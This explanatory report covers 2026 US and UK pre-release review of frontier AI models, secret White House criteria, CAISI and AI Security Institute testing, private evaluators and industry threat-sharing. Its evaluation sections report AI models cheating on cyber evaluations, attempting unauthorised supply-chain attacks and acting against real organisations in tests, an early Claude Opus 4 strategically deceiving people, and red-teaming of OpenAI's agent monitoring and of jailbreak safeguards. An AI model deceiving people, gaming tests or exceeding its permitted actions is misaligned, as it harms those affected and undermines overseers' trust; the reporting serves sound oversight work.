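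On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The restriction had lasted 12 days, less than half the review period in the executive order. The precedent was probably more serious for OpenAI than the delay.

### The unpublished framework

Officials announced on 3 August that they had finished the voluntary framework required by the order. They would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The next day, White House staff discussed it privately with companies.

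What outsiders know comes mostly from people who attended those meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives the most detailed account:

| Subject | Reported terms | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks | What counts as "state-of-the-art" or as a national security risk |
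| Open models | Excluded; nothing in the framework restricts them after release | Whether a developer could volunteer one for review |
| Timing | Developers should submit a version close to the one they plan to release | What happens if the review finds a serious problem |
| Security | High-security storage, with detailed logs of who uses the model | Whether the government would hold the weights itself |
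| Reviewers | Officials from several agencies | Who makes the final decision |
| Trusted partners | Early access to covered models | How to qualify, and whether foreign governments can |

The framework also limits employees' access to a model during the 30 days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, understands this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, the limit would address a danger that many proposals for regulation overlook, which is that a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before outsiders know it exists. It would also slow the developer's research, since its staff use new models to help build the next ones.

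The reported definition seems narrower than the executive order's, which based coverage on cyber capabilities and did not distinguish between open and closed models. Leaving out open models makes some practical sense. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can limit access to trusted partners, and a voluntary American review would be unlikely to attract Chinese developers such as DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. But an American company could avoid review of a dangerous model by publishing its weights, which it could not undo.

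The companies at the White House on 4 August included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Fortune (2026) also mentions "a variety of smaller companies", but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a report that the White House generally left out smaller and open-source developers. These accounts could both be true if officials invited a few small companies but left out most. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials went through the framework.

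Developers of open models told Nolan that they didn't know whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". A hospital choosing between two models of similar quality might well pick the one the NSA had reviewed, even if the reviewers didn't mean to endorse it. But a small developer outside the framework avoids the delay and cost of taking part. Exclusion could therefore help or hurt smaller companies, and they can't plan for either without the framework's text.

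The framework may not have been complete even then. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reports that the participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details.

### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

The executive order also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws. On 14 July the White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle. The Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security run it with technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

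Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in software that controls pumps at hundreds of water companies. The clearinghouse can check whether someone else has already found it, ask another participant to confirm it, and pass it to the software's maker. It can then tell the water companies which patch to install first. This process could reduce duplicate reports like those maintainers received during Glasswing.

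The White House said that Gold Eagle had already started to receive and rank software flaws, but gave few details of how it works. *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that it was unclear which companies would take part, how they would choose the software to test, and whether anyone had promised to fix the flaws they found. The White House also did not explain how long participants could keep a flaw to themselves before telling other users of the same software.

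Three days after the launch, CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating who could use frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, citing two unnamed people. The partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval, according to The Next Web's summary of the report, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. One source said that Gold Eagle would also put the White House in charge of access to the models.

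The Next Web adds that the White House denied that it approves releases and said companies participate voluntarily. This does not quite contradict the report, because a government could let a developer decide when to release a model and still insist on approving the first 100 users.

The official announcement of Gold Eagle is about software flaws and does not mention access to models. The executive order also puts the clearinghouse and the selection of partners in separate sections. If CNBC's source was right, officials had combined the two without announcing it. The claim that the government wanted to approve partners is more credible than the claim about Gold Eagle's role, because it fits what happened to Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June.

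Later events did not settle the matter. In August OpenAI was still reviewing Daybreak applications itself, and in October security teams were applying to Anthropic for its restricted tiers, though government officials may have checked the names afterwards. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme in September as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but companies did not know how to join.

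On 13 October Conner found that the administration had still not released the framework. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI said it was following a published procedure when it consulted the government about December's cryptography findings. By the end of the year, the leading developers were thus cooperating routinely with the government, but the rules for this cooperation remained private.

### What a developer risks by declining

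A developer has a legal right to stay out of the framework, but the risk of doing so depends on what else the government might do.

| Pressure | Evidence of its use | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce made Anthropic suspend foreign access to two models in June | Anthropic had cooperated on testing, and the framework did not exist yet |
| A direct request to limit a launch | OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 when the government asked | OpenAI agreed, so nobody knows what a refusal would have cost |
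| Control over early users | Anthropic needed approval before restoring Mythos 5 to US organisations | Export controls were still in force; the claim about later partner lists comes from unnamed sources |
| Exclusion from government work | The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February | The dispute was about military use, not pre-release review |
| Purchasing rules | An agency was considering new data standards for AI suppliers in June | No evidence connects the proposal to the framework |
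| Customers' preference for reviewed models | Smaller developers expect it | They have only described a fear, not lost sales |

Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reports that the General Services Administration's purchasing proposal would set privacy and security standards for models that process government information. WilmerHale expects voluntary terms of this kind to enter government purchasing standards and contracts over time. A developer could then refuse the review only by giving up some of its public-sector customers.

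None of these cases involved a developer that had declined a review under the framework, so they don't prove that the administration would punish one that did. But the government has the means to do so, and it used the two strongest against a leading developer within four months. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how the suspension of Anthropic's models affects industry compliance.

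People with very different politics have concluded that participation is voluntary only in name. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement de facto licensing in an article also by Conner. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Nolan much the same. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a "de facto involuntary" approval system and cites Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company has no room to refuse once the White House considers its model a national security risk.

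They are probably right about the largest developers of closed models. Anthropic lost its newest product for 18 days over a technique that, by its account, older models could match, and no rival would want to risk the same. "Licensing" is less accurate, because a licence normally comes with a standard, an application and a written decision, so a company that meets the standard can rely on the result. Anthropic had no such assurance, even after weeks of joint testing with the government.

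The word "voluntary" is more accurate for other companies. Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many developers of less advanced models, and officials assured companies in August that they would not ask for voluntary tests of open models for now. The administration could change its mind about either group, again without telling the public.

### Reasons for early access and for secrecy

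Early access is easier to defend than secrecy. A model that can find thousands of unknown flaws is useful to whichever side gets it first, and 30 days of early access would let the government repair some of its own systems before criminals could use the model against them. The NSA also knows things a developer does not, such as which foreign groups are trying to break into the power grid and what tools they lack, so it could recognise a dangerous ability that an ordinary tester would overlook.

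A government role in choosing partners also has advantages. Anthropic knows its customers but may not know which small company makes a component used in most American dams. Officials can set priorities across the country, and they don't own shares in Anthropic or compete with the companies applying for access.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If its tasks leaked, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold while remaining dangerous. The tasks might also reveal which systems the NSA considers easy to break into, or how it attacks foreign ones. Even the threshold is sensitive, because a foreign government could use it to measure how close its own models are to reaching it.

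These reasons apply much less to the rest of the framework. The order requires only the benchmarking process to be classified, and officials have shown the framework to several competing companies. Publishing how a utility can apply to be a trusted partner would not help anyone attack it. A complete list of partners might show a thief who wanted a restricted model whose staff to target, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already named many of their partners. The White House declined to explain the secrecy to Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*).

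The Congressional Research Service warns that early access would also make federal systems an attractive target for attackers, because those systems would hold sensitive details about many models and cyber threats. The reported storage rules and access logs address that risk, but outsiders can't check whether they are adequate.

### Criteria nobody can read or appeal against

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that secrecy about the governance of such an important technology is inconsistent with democratic values and would probably damage public trust. The coalition also wanted Congress to see the framework before writing laws on the subject. In a separate statement, Americans for Responsible Innovation compared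 AI with banking, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation.

Secret criteria make it hard for outsiders to tell favouritism from an honest decision. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuses the Democrats. It also imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving one from a rival company in which his family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened.

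The same problem arises in ordinary cases. Suppose a company that makes hospital software applies for early access and hears nothing. It doesn't know whether the developer or the government turned it down. If it was rejected for having too few customers, it can't do much. If officials confused it with a foreign firm with a similar name, it could correct the mistake, but only after learning of it and finding someone with the authority to reconsider.

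The executive order provides no such appeal and creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Executive orders normally disclaim enforceable rights in this way, and the disclaimer doesn't remove rights under other laws. A developer that receives an export directive can still go to court, as Legion Legaltech did over Fable 5. A company left off a partner list is in a much weaker position, because the government may never have issued a decision for the company to challenge.

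Foreign users have the least protection. Glasswing had partners in more than 15 countries when the Commerce Department cut off access for all foreigners, and Axios observed that the decision might lead governments and companies abroad to avoid building on American AI. A power company abroad that relies on a restricted model to find flaws now has to consider that the US government could cut off its access at short notice.

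Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants Congress to establish a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants to require disclosure and court review whenever an administration restricts a model. Under either proposal, the NSA could still keep its test questions secret. The administration could answer much of the criticism without new legislation by publishing the criteria for choosing partners, naming the official who decides, and giving rejected applicants a reason and a second review.

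## Testing by government institutes and independent evaluators

Government scientists had been testing unreleased models under voluntary agreements for years before the new framework under the executive order. The main government testers are CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the UK AI Security Institute, which Britain set up in 2023. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research do similar work. None of them can stop a release, and they can only report their findings to the developer and, if their terms allow it, to the public.

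### What happens during a test

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of two sets of tests. In May 2025 the UK institute began looking for ways around the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons and similar misuse. OpenAI gave the institute:

- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards;
- versions of its models with certain guardrails removed;
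- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse.

OpenAI also switched off some of its defences during the tests, including the system that bans suspicious accounts. A real attacker would have none of these advantages, but switching off bans saves testers the time of opening new accounts, and turning off one layer of protection at a time lets them find out which layer failed.

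The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week during a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testing lasted far longer than the few days Charnock and colleagues found to be usual. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI addressed some by changing the product and others by correcting how it enforced its policies or retraining its classifiers. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end.

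CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI gave CAISI staff early access so they could learn how the system was built, and CAISI later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

Fixing these flaws was an easy choice for OpenAI because the repairs were quick and the reports were private. A developer would face a harder choice if a test showed that its model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, and the only reliable remedy was months of retraining. The developer would still decide what to do. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that neither the AI companies nor the rest of the US government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

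Developers can also control how the public hears about a test. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is only a few paragraphs long and refers readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites for the details. Secrecy made sense until OpenAI had fixed its safeguards, but even afterwards the fullest account of their flaws came from OpenAI.

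### CAISI's agreements

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. Each company signed a memorandum setting out how the institute would get access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The two institutes had agreed that April to test models together and share access to them. By the end of 2024, they had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published evaluations of both.

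The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI and renegotiated the agreements. On 5 May 2026, CAISI also announced agreements with Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the new terms. CAISI can test models before and after release, including in classified facilities. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies may take part and give feedback through a task force CAISI convenes.

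NIST's announcements do not include the text of the old or new agreements, so outsiders cannot compare them clause by clause. The announcements focused mostly on safety risks and how to reduce them in 2024, but mostly on national security in 2026, when NIST also said the agreements would help the government understand "the state of international AI competition".

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models. NIST did not list the evaluations or describe their results, so the number shows that developers were cooperating but not whether the tests changed anything.

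The Commerce Department soon took the announcement off its website, as Rozen (2026) reported on 11 May in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The link first led to an error page and later to CAISI's own site. The department did not immediately explain why.

In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Gizmodo, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish where possible. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's published work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses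 avoid unsafe models.

Despite the ban, CAISI and the UK institute published a joint assessment in July of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The next month Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna (2026) asked the commerce secretary to justify the blocked reports and CAISI's rapid changes of leadership. The White House had removed one director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months.

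Budd and Khanna were both concerned about Chinese models, but the public loses most when nobody publishes test results for an American developer's unreleased model. Only the developer and a few testers have seen such a model, so other researchers can't repeat the tests as they can with Kimi K3, which they can download.

CAISI is also small. It had about $15 million in funding in 2026, and Transformer reports that the UK institute had almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff. According to the same article, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the model offline in June, but the results had little influence on that decision. The article also says that in the published documentation for their mid-2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is weak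 evidence about CAISI's skill, because CAISI may have reported its findings through classified channels.

### The UK institute's agreements

Britain has published its memoranda with developers, though they are vague. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which signed a memorandum with OpenAI in July 2025. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides "may" expand OpenAI's existing work with the institute and set up a programme for sharing technical information.

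DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (December 2025) is firmer. It runs for 36 months and gives the institute "priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's frontier models. Google DeepMind also agreed to share more information about what its models can do, including signs that AI progress is speeding up.

Both memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. Neither specifies how long the institute may test a model, whether it gets a version without safeguards, what it may publish, or what Google or OpenAI must do if a test goes badly. Google could therefore describe either three days or three months with a new model as priority access.

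A separate research agreement with Google covers joint work as well as testing. Google DeepMind (2025) promises to share proprietary models, data and ideas with the AI Security Institute and to publish findings together. The institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists how to monitor a model's written reasoning and how AI affects the economy among the first subjects. In May 2026 the institute announced a partnership with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI, the same day CAISI announced its own agreement with the company.

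The DSIT memoranda also cover business. Google will explore offering its Gemini models to British government departments and try to develop a version based on England's national curriculum. OpenAI will explore ways to help build AI infrastructure in Britain. The department that runs the testing institute therefore also wants investment and services from the companies being tested. Google's memorandum includes a promise that taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it bids for contracts. This protects rival bidders but would not protect a researcher whose findings embarrassed an important investor.

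It is reassuring that the institute has published unfavourable findings. In July 2026 it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised software supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### What the public learned about GPT-6.2 Astra

The AI Security Institute publishes some of its results in detail. On 1 December 2026 it released *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which covers three OpenAI models. The institute had built Zero Energy, a simulation of a company's computer network, and reviewed the design for security weaknesses. Its earlier simulations had a known way in, but it planted none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find and use its own route.

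GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network on all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute's accompanying blog post gives a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. No model had finished the AI Security Institute's earlier 32-step attack, on a more weakly defended network, until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

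Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result suggests that a capable model without safeguards might soon break into a well-designed network, in some cases for less than the price of a train ticket. It does not show whether the safeguards on the public version would prevent this.

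In response to the result, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The institute also said its findings supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk. This kind of outside check is useful because a developer that rated its own model too low would have to explain why the institute's result was so different.

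### The dispute over who tests first

The British institute could publish that test only because OpenAI was cooperating. A few months earlier, the institute's access had been in doubt. In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had never before excluded the institute from its pre-release tests. Ruberry (2026) described in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* British fears that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

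On 24 September, Politico reported a likely explanation: the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

Anthropic seems to have complied. It declined to comment to Politico, but it had limited Mythos 5.1 to "a set of U.S. organizations" when it announced the model, and it said it was working with the government to expand access to U.S. and foreign partners.

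OpenAI's response is less clear. It declined to comment to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Neither company answered Kelly's questions. Four days after Politico's story, the institute published its critical findings on GPT-6 Astra, so it had been able to test at least one recent OpenAI model, though possibly before the request or after the model's release.

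An ordinary public launch of Claude Opus 5.5 would not have solved the institute's problem. Its staff would have had the same access as the public, so they would have been testing the model with its safeguards on, and it would have been too late for the developer to fix a serious flaw before the public could exploit it.

The White House wanted to secure American systems before developers shared their models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

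The order of testing matters a lot when time is short. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 September and plans to launch it on 5 October. If the US government uses the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows and the British institute has to wait, the institute gets four days. If both test at once, the institute gets a month and the US government gives up only going first. The institute's record of finding flaws in American models suggests that developers would also lose out if it had less time to test.

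A senior US official told Politico that the request had been "our policy with every new frontier model". This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 agreement between the institutes to share access, or with Anthropic's spring tests of Fable 5, which involved both governments before the launch. The official may have meant only that the Americans had always got access first. In that case, what changed in September was that the British did not get access before release.

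On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again share models with the institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the report and added that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded. The December test supports the report, because the institute is unlikely to have used GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards unless OpenAI arranged it. The test doesn't show whether the institute got the model before the public did.

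The White House did not need a law to interrupt the British tests or, it appears, to let them resume. British ministers had no right of access to enforce, because companies give the institute access voluntarily, and they have stronger reasons to please Washington than London.

### Private evaluators and their terms

Private evaluators depend on developers' goodwill too. METR, an American nonprofit, studies how well AI agents can complete long tasks without human help. Apollo Research, based in London, specialises in testing whether models deceive people or pursue hidden goals. Irregular, a security company, tests how well models can hack.

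METR has relied mainly on donations and has said that developers do not pay it for evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. Not charging developers removes the most obvious conflict of interest, the risk of losing a customer, but an unpaid evaluator still depends on developers, who can withdraw the access it needs to produce results.

METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 includes a note about METR's independence. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report before publication. METR added that this was not true of any other report on its website at the time.

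In May 2025, Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it strategically deceived people at a high rate, and advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic published this advice in its own system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks. It later released a newer version in which it believed the problem was largely fixed.

In 2026 two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. Two researchers had deep access for three weeks, according to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published in October.

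| Evaluation | What the evaluator could use | Who published the results |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, OpenAI's biological safeguards (2025) | Prototypes, models with guardrails removed, internal guidance | Mainly OpenAI |
| Apollo Research, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | An early version of the model | Anthropic, in its system card |
| METR, GPT-5 (2025) | The unreleased model and sensitive information about it | METR, after OpenAI's approval |
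| METR and Redwood Research, OpenAI's internal monitoring (2026) | Deep access for three weeks | METR |
| UK institute, GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | The model without its cyber safeguards | The institute |

In 2025 the developer either wrote the public account or had to approve it, while in 2026 the evaluators published both of that year's accounts themselves. Evaluators may be getting better terms, but five cases are too few to be sure, and a report under the evaluator's name does not by itself show how much of it the developer could change.

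A developer has good reasons to see an evaluator's draft, which may misdescribe how a system works or reveal a trade secret or an attack that still works. A right to approve the whole report is much broader. If METR had written that a model was too dangerous to release, a company with that right could have asked for softer language or withheld its approval. METR did not say that OpenAI had done so, but readers could not see the first draft to check.

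The subject of a test also affects how much a developer wants to control the result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in Irregular's main test, which uses real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges. Greater hacking ability is a danger, but it is also evidence of a stronger model, which some customers will want to buy. Customers generally do not want a model that deceives its users or has safeguards that do not work, so OpenAI has more reason to control the results of tests for those problems.

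### What an unwelcome result can cost an evaluator

An evaluator that embarrasses a developer risks getting less testing time, a less useful version of the model, or no invitation next time. The developer does not have to give a reason, and outsiders would struggle to tell punishment from a scheduling problem. A small evaluator may therefore soften a report without being asked. Such self-censorship leaves little trace, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it is rare.

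The UK institute's experience in autumn 2026 is better evidence. It published unfavourable findings about GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, and by December it had published tests of the next Astra model with the safeguards off, so OpenAI evidently did not withdraw its access. The institute is not a typical evaluator, however, because it is government-funded and a company that wants to sell to British ministries would hesitate to offend it. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff does not have that leverage.

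The US government stopped CAISI from publishing its results, though the developers might have been willing to let them come out. Public funding protects a tester from the developers it tests, but it also gave the administration more control over CAISI.

Developers can also have honest reasons to restrict a tester. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests. The institute said the test covered seven models in 122 runs. A later post examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised supply-chain attack. The institute published an incident report and tightened the security of its testing systems. A developer could reasonably ask for stricter precautions before handing over another model without safeguards, but it could also use the incident as an excuse to keep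 out a tester it found inconvenient.

Evaluators have a few protections. They don't need permission to test a model whose weights are public, as CAISI and the UK institute did with Kimi K3. They can also test any commercial product after release, though with its safeguards on and often under terms of service the developer wrote. Several evaluators testing the same model protect one another to some extent, because a developer that suppresses one evaluator's bad result risks another finding the same thing.

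A better contract would help more. Before the test begins, a developer could agree to let the evaluator publish any conclusions it reaches, and keep only the right to correct factual errors and remove details that would help an attacker. The developer could also accept a deadline for its comments, so that it could not block a report by never finishing the review. OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws CAISI found, which suggests that such a deadline could often be short.

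Financial auditing shows the limits of relying on contracts. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, which is a well-known conflict of interest, but the law requires public companies to have one, so a public company that dismisses an auditor it dislikes must find another. In most cases, an AI developer that dislikes every evaluator can operate without one.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require each frontier developer to have an independent auditor licensed by CAISI. Transformer notes that developers could still ignore the auditors' recommendations. A more modest bill, which the House science committee considered in June 2026, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its existing role into law, making it harder for an administration to abolish. To protect CAISI's findings as well, Congress would have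 to give it an explicit right to publish them.

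## Rival developers sharing threats, test results and capability measures

AI developers compete for the same customers, but a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, so they have good reason to warn each other. Six agreed to do so in 2025. Some have since tested each other's models, worked together against Chinese companies that copy their models, and proposed common limits on how capable AI should become. Competition law makes agreeing on limits far riskier than exchanging warnings.

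### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. All six signed a voluntary agreement announced on 28 March 2025 in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards or corrupt it, for example by planting bad training data;
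- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, including who is behind them and what methods they use;
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act without human control.

Companies may use information they receive from rivals only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, fixing a company's own weaknesses and creating training data to close a known safety gap. Suppose Google finds a prompt that gets models to explain how to make a nerve agent, and shares it with OpenAI. OpenAI could try the prompt on its own models and retrain any that answered, but it could not use Google's report in a sales pitch against Google.

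The Forum has built what it calls legal and technical infrastructure to keep these exchanges confidential and protect intellectual property. Its publications don't explain whether reports go through its own staff or directly between companies, whether a company can keep a report from one particular rival, or how soon a recipient must respond. The closest thing to an example is from before the agreement, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

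Governments don't automatically receive the information that Forum members share with each other. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with them, although many developers have their own voluntary channels to agencies such as CAISI. Developers outside the Forum, including SpaceX's AI division, don't take part in the sharing, but the Forum plans to try including some non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

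The best-documented case of one Forum member finding a flaw in another's model is Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5, which led to the export controls of June 2026. No public evidence connects that report to the Forum's channel, but the case shows that members risk such controls if a warning reaches the government before the developer can fix the problem.

### What the sharing has achieved

The Frontier Model Forum's account of its first year is positive but vague. In its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or hacking that either a researcher or an attacker might ask. In May it added that the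 sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, without describing any.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, gave Congress little more detail in June. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) lists the sharing mechanism among the Forum's achievements, along with more than $10 million in funding for security research and evaluations. The funding figure doesn't show how many warnings the Forum's members have exchanged or whether anyone acted on them.

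Outsiders therefore have no figures for judging the agreement. The Forum could publish the number of reports each year, the share that led a recipient to change something, and how long those changes typically took, without helping attackers. Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws has many gaps, but VulnCheck was still able to use it to count the fixes and criticise the result.

The lack of figures matters because Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones. His reasoning is sensible, since people share more readily with those they already trust. But the Forum runs one of those channels, and without figures Congress would have to rely on the Forum's own assurance that it works.

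### Distillation by Chinese developers

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation has many legitimate uses, but the companies call it adversarial when an outsider breaks their terms of service to build a competing model.

Someone copying AI models can hide by spreading requests across thousands of accounts at, say, three developers, so that each sees only part of the operation. If the developers shared payment details or patterns in the prompts, they might recognise that a single customer was behind all the accounts.

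The safety argument is that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole told Congress that hackers linked to a foreign state could use the copied abilities against the United States, and that any criminal could do the same if the copier publishes its model's weights. He noted that attackers had already used models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that others have accused of distilling American models.

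Developers also have a clear commercial interest in preventing others from distilling their models. A developer that has spent billions of dollars on training a model doesn't want to compete with a cheap copy of it. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), distillation can reproduce an advanced model "at a fraction of the cost".

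The cooperation protects both safety and revenue, but not always equally. If a Chinese company copied Claude and gave the copy equally strong safeguards, criminals would gain little from it. Anthropic would still lose customers and presumably want to stop the copying, but the safety argument would then rest mainly on what the Chinese state might do with the model.

The 2025 agreement also doesn't clearly cover distillation. The Forum defines threats as unauthorised access to a model or manipulation of it, but a distiller may be a paying customer who breaks the rules. The May brief lists the same three categories as before and doesn't mention distillation. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition and export-control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable, so the companies may be unsure of their legal position.

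### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Both companies published their results on 27 August (OpenAI, 2025). All the models were already public, and OpenAI used Claude through an ordinary API. Each company relaxed some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests.

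OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas and compared them with its own models:

| Area | What OpenAI looked for | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | Whether a model follows its developer's rules when a user tries to override them | Claude did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 |
| Jailbreaks | Whether users can get around the safeguards trained into a model | Claude generally did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
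| Hallucination | Whether a model makes up facts | Claude refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more errors |
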